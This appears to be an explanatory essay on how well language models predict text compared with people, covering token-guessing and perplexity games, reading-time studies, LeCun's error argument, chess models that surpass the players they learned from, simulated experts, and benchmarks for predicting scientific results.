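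A recurrent network later reached 1.31 bits per character on Cover and King's passage, almost level with their best player. But the passage was only 75 characters long, which makes it a very small test. When Kontoyiannis ran one program on five fragments of that length from Jane Austen, its results ranged from 1.25 to 1.84 bits, so a different passage could easily have changed which did better. People may not have been close to the lowest possible score either. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* estimates the entropy at less than 1.1 bits, which the best programs of its time hadn't reached.

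### Guessing tokens

Shlegeris and colleagues built a website to compare people and models on next-token prediction, the task that models train on. The site showed players a random piece of a web page and asked for the single most likely next token, then revealed the correct one and asked for the next. Sixty people played for $30 an hour, some from the researchers' lab and others from a Facebook group.

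Over 18,530 guesses, the players were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3 on the same text. GPT-Neo-125M, a model with 125 million weights, beat every player. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

These scores are lower than Shannon's 80%, which came from the much easier task of guessing letters. Shannon noticed that most errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible. Someone who has seen "elepha" can easily guess the next two letters, while a player guessing tokens usually has to guess the whole word at once.

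Two details of the game could have favoured the models. The models might have seen some of the test pages in training, but GPT-Neo-125M guessed correctly about 48% of the time on both its training text and similar unseen text, so memorised pages probably explain little of the gap. The players also didn't know GPT-2's vocabulary, which often splits words in unexpected places. When the researchers counted only whole words, which made up 62% of the tokens, the gap shrank considerably. They couldn't tell how much of the change came from removing unfamiliar tokens, because the filter also removed many rare names, and models estimate how often those occur much better than people do.

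Ariel Goldstein and colleagues found a smaller gap in 2022, using the transcript of a podcast. The combined guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time, and GPT-2 was right 36% of the time.

### Estimating human perplexity

Shlegeris and colleagues also tried to estimate people's perplexity. Nobody can give probabilities for 50,000 tokens, and asking people how likely they thought the right token was would reveal the answer. Instead, 54 people saw up to 120 tokens of a web page and two candidates for the next token. One was the true token, and the other came from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million weights. Participants gave the probability that a candidate was the true one by choosing from eleven answers (1%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, and 99%). They made 1,640 comparisons over 120 contexts.

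The calculation from these answers to a perplexity goes as follows.

1. Each answer gives a ratio. If a player gives the true token 80% and its rival 20%, the player thinks the rival is a quarter as likely.
2. The ratios for all tokens would give the player's probability for the true one. Suppose there were only three tokens, and a player thought each of the two rivals was half as likely as the true token. Counting the true token's ratio to itself, the ratios add up to $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} = 2$, so the player's probability for the true token is 1/2.
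3. With a real vocabulary this would take about 50,000 questions per context. The researchers therefore ask only about rivals that GPT-2 small generates, which are mostly plausible ones. They divide each ratio by GPT-2's probability for that rival, so that a rival that appears one time in five counts five times as much. With enough draws, the average of these numbers approaches the full sum.
4. The logarithm of the average is the player's log loss on the true token. Averaging this over all the contexts gives the human loss, and raising 2 to that power gives the perplexity.

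Write $h$ for the human probabilities, $g$ for GPT-2's, $y$ for the true token, $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the rivals and $r(x_j, y)$ for the ratios that players give. Then

$$-\log_2 h(y) = \log_2 \sum_x \frac{h(x)}{h(y)} \approx \log_2\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{r(x_j, y)}{g(x_j)}\right)$$

To reduce random error, the researchers estimate the difference between the human loss and GPT-2 small's, then add GPT-2 small's known loss. They also combine answers from different people, which assumes that everyone has the same probabilities in a given context.

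Taking the rivals from GPT-2 creates a problem with incentives. A player who thinks GPT-2's probabilities are as good as the real ones should answer 50% every time, because a token that is likely in real text is just as likely to come from GPT-2. The researchers solve this by multiplying each score by the probability that GPT-2 gave to the true token. If a player answers $p$ for token $x$ and $1-p$ for token $y$, the expected score is then proportional to

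$$h(x)\log p + h(y)\log(1-p)$$

A player's expected score is highest when $p = \frac{h(x)}{h(x)+h(y)}$, which is the answer the researchers need. But the method only works if players understand the scoring, and some found it confusing.

People scored worse than GPT-2 small, but it is hard to say how much worse they are at prediction. Some of their measured loss probably reflects how badly they put their expectations into numbers. Log loss penalizes such errors heavily, and a person who predicts well might still be bad at judging whether a word has a 1% or a 0.01% chance.

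The eleven allowed answers make this worse. A player who is certain of the true token can give it at most 99%, so each rival keeps a ratio of at least 1/99. Over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, these ratios would add up to more than 500, a loss of about 9 bits. The effect in the experiment is much smaller because each context has only about ten rivals, nearly all of them plausible. The researchers also checked how models do when restricted to the same eleven answers. When they rounded all the answers more coarsely, the models' perplexity rose significantly but the human figure hardly changed, which suggests that people's answers were already quite rough.

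Another error favours people, because it tends to make the estimated loss too low, especially for predictors that differ a lot from GPT-2. A rival that GPT-2 gives a very low probability but a person finds plausible adds a huge amount to the average, and a sample of ten will usually miss it. When the researchers tested the method on two other models with about 40 rivals per context, it underestimated the loss by up to half a bit. They think the gap between people and models is much larger than that.

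After peer review, one of the researchers wrote that the first version had slightly overstated the results. The researcher became less sure about the comparison with GPT-2 small, but remained confident that people do much worse than even the smallest base models in practical use, such as one with 1.6 billion weights.

### The claim that people have a perplexity of 12

In a 2020 presentation, Steve Omohundro put human perplexity at about 12, compared with 20.5 for GPT-3, which would make people much better predictors. The figure of 12 comes from a 2017 study by Xiaoyu Shen and co-authors. They asked people to rate sentences from 0 (clearly inhuman) to 3 (clearly human) and divided the number of 3s by the number of 0s. They then fitted a curve relating this score to the perplexity of several language models, and extended it to estimate the perplexity that would correspond to human writing.

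Shlegeris and colleagues reject this figure mainly because it depends on extrapolating a curve far beyond the models used to fit it, the best of which was a small recurrent network. The two perplexities also come from different collections of text, though this matters less. The study also did not test people's predictions. Its method measures how human a text looks and relies on the assumption that people who write well also predict well.

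Cover and King's betting experiment allows a rough comparison of people with models. Tokens in the web text average about 4.5 characters, so the players' combined result of 1.25 bits per character would be about 5.6 bits per token, or a perplexity of 49. GPT-Neo-125M's perplexity is about 29 on text it hadn't trained on, give or take 11, while GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, gets about 12. A biography is very different from web text, and the players didn't have to predict capitals or punctuation. Still, the players were patient and had the whole book up to the test passage, and their combined perplexity was about four times GPT-J's.

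### Whether the contest is fair to people

One reader of the researchers' first write-up compared the contest with Go. Programs count as superhuman at Go because they beat people who have trained for years and were the best of a large population. Nobody has trained that way at guessing tokens. One of the researchers agreed that it would be interesting to see how good people could get if token guessing were a competitive sport. The researcher guessed that the best players would still lose to GPT-3 but wasn't sure about GPT-2.

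Another reader thought that people and models weren't doing the same task. Text goes straight into a language model, while a person has to read a screen, make a conscious guess and enter it. The brain may predict language much better than people can report, and a language model couldn't do the human version of the task, since it can't see the screen or use a mouse. The reader also pointed out that people learn language from much less text. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, estimate that an English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many.

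A third reader replied that a calculator is useful because it does arithmetic better than people, even though it doesn't have to read the numbers from a page. The reply seems right about the training data, because the ceiling argument is about how capable a model can become, however much text it needs to get there.

The point about conscious guesses is harder to dismiss, because it suggests the games may not measure people's real ability. We can test it by measuring what people expect without asking them.

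### What reading times show

People read predictable words faster, so the time they spend on each word shows roughly how much they expected it. Oh and Linzen tested how well the probabilities from language models of many sizes accounted for reading times. For one set of texts, readers pressed a key to reveal each word, and for another, researchers tracked their eye movements.

At first, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better, which agrees with older studies. But beyond a certain level of accuracy, further improvement made the match worse. Studies from about 2022 onwards found the same reversal. Words are more predictable to the newer models than to readers, so the models' lead in the guessing games probably isn't only because people report their guesses badly. But we can't convert reading times into a human perplexity, so we don't know how large the lead is.

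Oh and Linzen think the models' advantage comes from memory. Someone who reads "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" can predict "Tupelo" only if they know where he was born. Models predict names like this much better than readers do, and the gap is wider for larger models. Models trained on less text match reading times better. In another study that Oh and Linzen describe, some training on biology and physics textbooks helped models match the reading of people who knew those subjects, but too much made the match worse.

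Models also retain earlier text much better than people do. When a passage repeats, they can give the repeated words a probability close to 1. People predict these words less accurately, and read them more slowly than they would if they remembered the passage word for word. Limiting a model's access to earlier words makes it match human reading better. Oh and Linzen describe some of the evidence about memory as preliminary, since much of it is correlational.

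Predicting the word "Tupelo" in a sentence about Elvis's birthplace requires only knowledge that people have already put into text. A model that knows millions of such facts and never forgets the beginning of a document could easily beat any person at prediction without understanding medicine or physics better than the experts who wrote about them. It may also understand them better, but these tests don't show that it does.

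In some ways, larger models are more like people. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared the predictions of models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights with people's answers to 3,085 unfinished sentences. Psychologists had written the sentences for experiments, and each had at least 100 human answers. In general, the larger models ranked people's answers better. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people's most common answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". The largest model's top five were "swarm", "bee", "colony" and two word fragments that probably begin "hive" and "wasp". Smaller models depended more on which words often appear together.

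Even the best match was only moderate, with a rank correlation of 0.48. When three quarters of people gave the same word, the model assigned it a probability of only about a quarter. Jacobs and Grobol treat this as poor calibration, but it may also arise because people's guesses and the model's probabilities measure different things. If everyone names the word they think most likely, they could all give the same answer even though writers would use that word only a third of the time. A model that correctly gave that word a probability of one third would then seem to underrate it.

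This difference may also explain why larger models match people's answers better but their reading times worse. Learning more about meaning helps a model predict the words that people would suggest. But it also predicts names and facts that most readers don't expect, and those affect reading times even though few people would have suggested them.

### Predicting better but writing worse

GPT-2 small predicted web text better than people did in the perplexity game, but it wrote far worse than they do. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a predictor has to use part of its capacity on details that may help it predict the next token but that no reader would notice when judging whether a text makes sense.

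The way log loss works also explains much of the gap. Suppose a model is perfect except that, at every token, it puts 1% of its probability on something no sensible writer would write. This costs it only

$$-\log_2 0.99 \approx 0.0145 \text{ bits per token.}$$

If a model has a 1% chance of writing an absurdity at each token, there is a 99.3% chance that it will write at least one in 500 tokens, since $0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$. These absurdities barely affect the loss, which is averaged over text that people wrote, where they never occur. A person writing the same passage would probably avoid them all, yet could have a loss several bits per token higher than the model's when predicting someone else's text.

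One commenter argued that calling such models superhuman at "language modelling" is therefore misleading, and suggested testing whether people can distinguish long generated texts from real ones. Someone replied that if the aim is to sample from what people write, people are perfect at it by definition and no machine can do better. The commenter's test can show whether a model writes well enough to pass for a person, but not whether it predicts text better than a person does.

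These results support Yudkowsky's safer claim that being human isn't enough to do GPT's task, because people perform worse at it than small models. But they also show that a model can predict text better than people long before it has most of their other abilities, so we can't use human performance in these games to find the loss at which a model would match people in general. We also can't tell from an average over ordinary web text whether training still rewards medical or mathematical ability beyond the human level.

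### LeCun's argument about accumulating errors

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that models which write one token at a time will fail at long outputs however well they predict single tokens. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of acceptable answers, and it can never get back, then an answer of $n$ tokens is acceptable with probability

$$(1-e)^n$$

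This falls exponentially with length. The calculation is the same as for the 500-token passage, except that LeCun assumes one error makes the whole answer wrong.

People who defend the argument often add that errors should lead to more errors, because the model trains only on text that others wrote, mostly people, but when it writes, it has to continue from its own tokens, including its mistakes. One defender gave an example from chess commentary, where ChatGPT might write that the queen was captured when it wasn't. Chess books don't contain that kind of error, so the model continues as if the queen were gone and soon suggests nonsensical moves. The defender had asked ChatGPT whether its illegal moves were legal, and it almost never changed its answer.

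Others replied that a model's output needn't become less like its training data as it gets longer. The prompts that people type are already unusual, and models can handle them. A model generates tokens to which it assigns high probability, so a long answer could become more typical as it goes on. One commenter proposed having ChatGPT play several games of chess in a row to see whether its moves kept getting worse.

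The formula also depends heavily on the assumption that the model can never recover. Suppose that a model goes wrong with probability 1% at each token, but once it has gone wrong, it has a 10% chance per token of noticing and correcting the mistake. In the long run, the share of the time it spends in error is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.10} \approx 9\%$$

and this doesn't grow with the length of the text. A mistake that the model corrects while reasoning doesn't have to affect its final answer at all.

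LeCun's argument has not held up well as a forecast. Current models can write working programs and correct mathematical solutions that are thousands of tokens long, and they often find and fix their own mistakes. If the formula applied to a 10,000-token solution that a model gets right half the time, the model's error rate would have to be below 0.007% per token. Models probably now make fewer mistakes and also recover from more of them.

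But next-token prediction can't fully explain these models' success, because developers also train them with reinforcement learning, which scores text the models have written themselves. A base model gets much less practice at continuing from its own mistakes. LeCun was right that a low loss on human text doesn't guarantee good long outputs, but that doesn't mean a model that writes one token at a time can't produce them.

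## Models trained on weaker players and partial experts

Chess players have ratings based on their results, which makes it easier to compare a model's ability with that of the people it learned from. The comparison is harder for ordinary web text because nobody has graded the people who wrote it. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess ratings to test whether a model can play better than the people whose games it learned to predict. They call it transcendence when a model performs better than every source of its training data.

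Three transformers with 50 million weights each learned from games played in 2023 on Lichess, a free chess site. One learned only from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and the last up to 1500. Each game was a line of text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6", and the models learned to predict it character by character. They had no access to the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

Each model then played 300 games against three weakened versions of Stockfish. The researchers had estimated the ratings of these versions from games against other programs on Lichess. A model lost the game if it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

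At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 (elsewhere the paper gives about 1450 for the 1000 model). By the usual formula for chess ratings, a player should score about 95% against someone 500 points weaker and 76% against someone 200 points weaker. The models didn't beat their limits at higher temperatures, and the model limited to 1500 didn't beat its limit at any temperature.

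*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reports that the average rating on Lichess was 1525 in 2020 and that only 5% of players were below 1000. So the first model learned from roughly the weakest 5% of players and became about as good as the average player.

### How choosing the likeliest move removes errors

Suppose a position has ten possible moves, and ten players each choose the best one 40% of the time. Their errors are spread evenly over the other nine moves, so they choose each of those about 6.7% of the time. A perfect predictor of these players gives the best move a probability of 0.4. If it samples moves from its predicted probabilities, it plays the best move 40% of the time, as the players do, but if it always plays the move it rates most likely, it plays the best move every time.

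Temperatures between 0 and 1 give results in between. Sampling at temperature $\tau$ means raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. In this example, the model picks the best move 55% of the time at a temperature of 0.75, 80% of the time at 0.5, and practically always at 0.001.

We choose the temperature after training, so it doesn't change the log loss. As with the medical question earlier, training penalises a model for giving the right answer more often than people do, so the improvement comes entirely from how we sample the moves.

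Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can't beat its best source without some such change, under certain assumptions. Write $f_1, \dots, f_k$ for the players' move probabilities, and suppose that all players are equally common in every position. The model with the lowest loss then reproduces their average, $\bar f$. If $R(f)$ is the average quality of moves drawn from $f$,

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

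Drawing a move from the average of the players' move probabilities is the same as picking a player at random and letting them move, so the result can't be better than the best player. A second theorem shows that always choosing the most likely move beats the best player if and only if drawing a move at any temperature below some positive value also does.

Under this theory, the sources can be very weak. If a single player has ten possible moves, chooses at random 90% of the time, and plays the best move otherwise, they will play the best move 19% of the time and each other move 9% of the time, so the most likely move is always the best one.

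Picking the most likely move also works when the players are specialists. Suppose there are ten moves in every position, and five players each play perfectly in a different fifth of all positions and at random elsewhere. Each player finds the best move 28% of the time overall. In every position, the average of the five players' move probabilities is 28% for the best move and 8% for each alternative, so a model that learns this average and picks the most likely move plays perfectly everywhere.

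Low-temperature sampling fails when players share an error. If each of the ten players plays the same wrong move 60% of the time, that move becomes the most likely one. A model that samples moves in proportion to their probability still finds the best move 40% of the time, but at a temperature near zero it never does. If players scatter their errors in 70% of positions and share them in the other 30%, the low-temperature model finds the best move 70% of the time, still more often than any player. It loses this advantage once players share their errors in 60% of positions.

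The real models also had to do something harder than counting votes. After about move 15, nearly every chess game is unique, so a model has to predict what a crowd of players would do in a position that none of them has seen. It can't do this without learning a good deal about chess. (The models also chose one character at a time, which can give a different result from choosing the likeliest move. If a pawn move has a probability of 40% and two knight moves have 30% each, the likeliest first character is the N for a knight.)

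### What happened in the games

To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the model limited to 1000 had played at a temperature of 0.001. For each of the model's turns, they sampled 100 moves from it at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Share of moves matching Stockfish's first choice |
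|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

The average gain was only about 2 percentage points, but it was concentrated in a few positions where a bad move would have done a lot of damage. The researchers think this concentration explains the higher rating, since weak players often play reasonably well until they make a serious blunder.

Even at the lowest temperature, the model's move differed from Stockfish's top move about 70% of the time. Some of those moves were probably almost as good, but real play is clearly far from the ten-player example.

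Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model limited to 1500 failed because its training games were less varied. On this view, a player rated 1000 plays roughly like a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. To check this, they sampled a million games below each limit and found that the entropy of the moves people chose in common positions fell as the limit rose. However, the analysis covers only three groups of players and positions that came up more than 100 times, mostly in openings and endgames.

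A network of this size may also be unable to get much above a 1500 rating without seeing the board, which would explain why two models that learned from quite different players ended up with about the same rating. Training a much larger network on the same games would help to tell these explanations apart.

A separate simulation used five artificial experts, each sorting data into ten classes by a slightly wrong rule. A model trained on their answers beat the best expert when the rules differed enough and the temperature was low. Lower temperatures also helped existing language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. That suggests the effect isn't limited to chess, but it doesn't show that these models surpassed their sources, because nobody knows how well the people who wrote their training text would have done on the same questions.

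Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability. If every player misses an idea, or only a few see it, the most likely move won't use it. This kind of improvement is therefore limited by the judgement of the crowd, which can be better than any member's but still depends on what its members can see.

### Maia and the mistakes that players share

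Maia, an earlier set of chess models, had shown signs of this effect. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and two co-authors trained nine networks to predict human moves, one for each 100-point range of ratings from 1100 to 1900. Each learned from 12 million games and plays the move it calculates a person is most likely to make.

In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report that every version of Maia plays better than the players it learned from. They compare the version trained on players rated 1100 to a committee of such players who average out each other's mistakes. They don't say how much better it plays, and they note that it still makes many human-like blunders.

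Those blunders are far from random. When a person makes a terrible mistake, such as giving away a queen, Maia predicts the exact move more than 25% of the time. Since Maia picks the most likely move, it would make the same mistake in those positions. In one example, the Maia models predict that players stop choosing a tempting but wrong pawn move at a rating of around 1500. A model trained only on players below that level would repeat the mistake at low temperature.

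CSSLab (2020), the Toronto research group behind Maia, was surprised that a model could learn a style typical of players rated 1100. Weak play could have been good play with random blunders mixed in, which would have left no such style to learn. Bad moves are, however, harder to predict than good ones. *Maia-2* (2024), which describes a single network for all skill levels, attributes this partly to weaker moves being more random. Chess players' errors seem to differ enough that a vote among players improves on their individual play, but also to overlap enough that the vote stays well short of perfect play.

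The Maia experiments also bear on whether training rewards chess ability beyond that of the players. They compared Maia with Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero that learned by playing against itself. The strongest version of Leela they tested matched at most 46% of human moves, while a much weaker version matched at most 26%, so better chess helped with prediction up to a point. But each Maia matched more than 50% of the moves of players near its own level, and letting Maia search ahead before choosing a move lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

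People don't always play the move that careful calculation recommends, so a predictor that assumes they do will make more errors. The researchers added the search after training, and they measured how often the top prediction was right, not log loss. A network could still use superhuman chess knowledge to work out which threats a person would notice, but these results provide no evidence that predicting amateur games requires such knowledge.

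A network trained on human games may contain knowledge that it doesn't use to choose its ordinary moves. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, which learned from human games to predict moves and results. Against opponents rated 2500, a version that also searched ahead matched their strength much more closely than versions without search. The search used the network's estimates of who would win, which came entirely from human games, in a way that the training had never required.

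### Learning from a strong engine

If averaging explains these gains, they should mostly disappear when the source is a single strong player with few random errors to remove. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues studied almost exactly this case in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took positions from 10 million human games, had Stockfish evaluate each legal move for 50 milliseconds, and trained transformers to predict the resulting 15 billion evaluations. To play, a network rates every legal move and picks the one it rates highest, without looking further ahead.

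The largest network, with 270 million weights, reached an Elo rating of 2299 in a tournament between programs, while the version of Stockfish that evaluated its training positions reached 2711. The network solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, and Stockfish solved 99.8%. Ruoss and colleagues write that this kind of training is unlikely to produce a model much better than its source.

On Lichess, however, the same network was rated 2895 (grandmaster level) against people and 2299 against other programs. The researchers suggest several reasons for the gap, including that people resign lost positions and that programs punish small tactical errors more severely. The ratings in the transcendence experiment also came from games against programs, so comparisons with human players' ratings are less exact than they appear.

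The network's failure to overtake Stockfish fits the averaging explanation, but the network was also at a disadvantage because it has to estimate in 16 layers what Stockfish works out by searching. Its strength is good evidence that training can compress a long calculation into a fixed number of steps, which a predictor has to do when the writer had more time to think. The researchers argue that memorization can't explain the network's strength, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that weren't in the training data.

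They also compared small networks trained on equal amounts of data from Stockfish. Those that learned its judgements ended up about 250 rating points above one that learned only which move it preferred. A chosen move doesn't show how bad the alternatives were. Records of an expert's judgements can therefore teach a model more than records of the same expert's choices.

### Simulated experts with false beliefs

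Chess players differ mainly in skill, but people who write web text also differ in what they know. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies this using an artificial world of about 25,000 invented people, places and things, connected by 54,500 facts, such as that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss. The researchers copied the structure from real data and had a language model invent the names, so that no model could have learned these facts beforehand.

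Each simulated expert has its own version of this world, in which some facts are wrong because the researchers replaced one of the names with another of the same type, such as one country with another. The experts write short paragraphs from their own versions, and a language model trains on all the paragraphs together. The researchers then test the model by having it complete sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is".

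In the first experiment, every expert knew the same share of the facts, and the experts' errors were independent. The researchers varied the share, the number of experts and the temperature. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, GPT-2 answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

The number of experts matters because each expert keeps repeating its own false beliefs. If one expert writes all the text, its false belief is the most likely answer whenever it is wrong about a fact. If 100 experts write it, about 20 are right about a given fact, while the other 80 are spread over many different errors. The result follows quite directly from making the errors independent. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions.

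### Experts who write about what they know

A model can also benefit when people write mostly about subjects they understand. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 10% in the other's, so each scores 50% on a test split equally between the two fields. If each writes 80% of the text about their own field and the other writes the rest, a model that draws answers in proportion to that text will be right 74% of the time, since $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$.

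Here the model is better than either expert across both fields, without any change in temperature, although it doesn't beat the lawyer at law or the cryptographer at cryptography. This is the least controversial way for a model to surpass a person. The result doesn't contradict the theorem about averages, which assumes that every source is equally common on every question.

Abreu and colleagues prove a condition that any such gain must satisfy. Write $r_a(x)$ for how well expert $a$ answers question $x$, and $g_a(x)$ for the share of text on $x$ that comes from $a$, with the same notation for expert $b$. A model that reproduces their combined text can beat both only if

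$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\big(r_a(x) - r_b(x)\big)\big(g_a(x) - g_b(x)\big)\right] > 0$$

So, on average, whoever knows more about a question must also write more about it. But this isn't enough, because if the lawyer were better at both subjects, any text from the cryptographer would only make the model worse than the lawyer.

To test this, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each expert a different level of accuracy in each cluster. On average, an expert knew only 1% of all the facts in some runs and 10% in others. A setting called $\alpha$ controlled how closely experts kept to what they knew. If an expert was right about a cluster with probability $s$, they included a fact from it with probability

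$$\alpha s + (1-\alpha)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, an expert who knows 1% of a cluster includes only 1% of its facts. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the same expert includes about 21% of them and gets nearly all of those wrong. The model became more accurate as $\alpha$ rose from 0.8 to 1. It answered almost every question correctly when there were enough experts who kept to their subjects.

This is a more realistic source of improvement than independent errors alone, since lawyers do write more about law than cryptographers do. But the experiment doesn't fully test what happens when people share a misconception. The paper describes experts' errors as coming from separate random substitutions, so part of the gain may still come from averaging out independent errors. Non-experts also write confidently about subjects they don't understand, and on some topics they may write far more than the experts do.

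### Answers that no expert knew

The last experiment tested whether a model can answer questions that none of its sources could. One simulated expert might know that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another might know who governs Galadron Abyss. To say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died, the model has to combine the two facts.

Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-weight model on data from experts who each knew a single cluster of facts and made no errors. The data included six million paragraphs of single facts and up to 80,000 examples of combined facts. In every combined example, one expert knew both parts, but the test questions combined facts from two different experts.

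The model learned nearly all the single facts but answered only 34% of the test questions, even though the answers followed from the text. This is a modest improvement over the 20% scored by a simple rule that guesses the most common answer of the right type. Rewording the single facts in several ways raised the model's accuracy to 37%, but rewording the combined facts made no difference.

The researchers argue that a model should learn to combine facts when that is simpler than memorising each combined fact separately. To combine them, it has to store the single facts and learn one general procedure for linking them. This is simpler once the combined examples outnumber the single facts by more than a fixed amount, which accounts for the complexity of the procedure. A learner biased towards simple solutions should then learn the procedure and answer the new questions correctly.

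The experiment roughly meets that condition, with 80,000 combined examples and 54,500 single facts, unless the fixed term is large. Yet accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples, with no jump when linking became the simpler solution, and reached only 34%. This is another case where gradient descent doesn't find the simplest good solution.

Accuracy rose to more than 60% when the model could write the intermediate step before its answer. When asked which award went to the screenwriter of an invented film, for example, the model first names the screenwriter and then the award. Each step then needs only a fact that some expert knew, which removes the difficult part of the problem.

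Combining facts in this way can produce discoveries. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers linked fish oil to thinner blood, while others linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, to thicker blood. He was the first to suggest in print that fish oil could treat Raynaud's, and a small clinical trial published in 1989 gave the idea some support. The experiment by Abreu and colleagues is much simpler because its questions already specify which facts to combine, whereas Swanson had to find the question himself. Abreu and colleagues call that kind of ability "skill discovery" and leave it outside their framework.

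## What models can infer from text about outcomes and authors

Swanson's suggestion about fish oil was in effect a prediction about a trial nobody had run. If learning to predict text also teaches a model about the events behind it, as Sutskever and the doctor example suggest, models should be able to predict the results of real studies.

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* with a benchmark called BrainBench. Its main set has 200 pairs of abstracts, and the task is to pick the real one in each pair. The real abstract appeared in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. The other is a copy in which a neuroscientist changed the results, for example by turning a decrease into an increase, but left the background and methods alone.

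The researchers measured each model's perplexity on both versions of each abstract and took the version with lower perplexity as its choice, rather than asking it for an answer. Suppose the versions differ in one word, and the model gives "increased" a probability of 0.6 and "decreased" 0.3. Its loss is 1 bit lower on the version with "increased", and it gets the pair right if the study found an increase. In an abstract of 250 tokens, that difference changes the average loss by only 0.004 bits per token, so a model's overall perplexity is a weak measure of how well it predicts results.

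The human scores come from 171 neuroscientists with an average of ten years' experience. Each judged nine pairs, six from the main set and three in which GPT-4 had altered one version. They saw the same two versions as the models and had to answer without outside help. The paper doesn't mention a time limit.

The 15 models averaged 81.4% accuracy and the experts 63.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Experts who rated their knowledge of a pair's topic in the top fifth reached 66.2%. Base models did better than versions trained further for conversation, so the ability seems to come from next-token prediction. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* reports that the gap was smaller on the pairs that GPT-4 altered, but that the models were still clearly ahead.

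### Whether the models had read the answers

A model could also pass this test by remembering the real abstract. To check for memorisation, Luo and colleagues looked for text that a model predicts well but an ordinary compression program compresses poorly. They found this sign in the Gettysburg Address but not in the BrainBench abstracts. The check is weak, though, because scientific papers that some models had certainly trained on gave much the same results as papers they hadn't.

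A second check used publication dates. Abstracts from early 2023 were more likely to have circulated as drafts before the models' training ended, but the models did no better on them.

The best evidence comes from small networks trained from scratch on neuroscience articles, with drafts and the test abstracts left out. A network with 124 million weights scored 63%, about the same as the experts, and one with 774 million scored 72%.

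The advantage of these small networks may come from the breadth of their training text, which included 123,085 full articles. Reading those articles at one a day would take 337 years. Few people would say that a network with 124 million weights understands the brain as well as a neuroscientist does, so this breadth probably made up for much of what the network lacked.

To do well, the models needed the background and methods of the particular study, so they weren't just recalling which findings are common. They did much worse when they saw only the sentence with the altered result, or when the researchers mixed in sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield.

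Models and experts also found different pairs difficult. The correlation in difficulty was 0.15 between models and experts, but averaged 0.75 between models. In a follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on reversed scientific text also did well on BrainBench. The paper concludes that language models are general pattern learners, whether or not the input has the structure of human language.

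Two weaknesses in BrainBench's design could favour the models. An edited abstract may contain slightly unnatural wording, which a good predictor would detect without any knowledge of neuroscience. Journals are also more likely to publish some kinds of results, so a model can score higher by learning what gets published as well as what is true. Even so, the models predicted results that weren't in their training text better than experts who had the same information. This is good evidence that next-token prediction can produce better-than-expert judgement on at least this narrow task.

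### Other sciences and newer models

BrainBench is a poor test for newer models because they have probably read its abstracts. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. Some are multiple choice, while others require a number or a description of the result. Models scored between 14% and 26% on these questions, and a separate group of experts scored about 20%.

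So the models' large lead in neuroscience mostly disappeared. One reason may be that choosing between two finished abstracts is much easier than working out a result from scratch. The models did worst on questions that asked for a number. They had also been trained further after learning to predict text, and they were answering prompts, so the study is a less direct test of what prediction teaches. The strongest models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, date from late 2025, and current ones may do better.

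The experts were much better than the models at judging which of their answers to trust. They were right about 5% of the time when they thought an outcome was impossible to predict without the experiment, and about 80% of the time when they thought it was easy. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of their stated confidence. In BrainBench, however, models were more accurate when they were more confident. Luo and colleagues measured confidence there by the difference in perplexity, while Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate it. A network's probabilities may contain information that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

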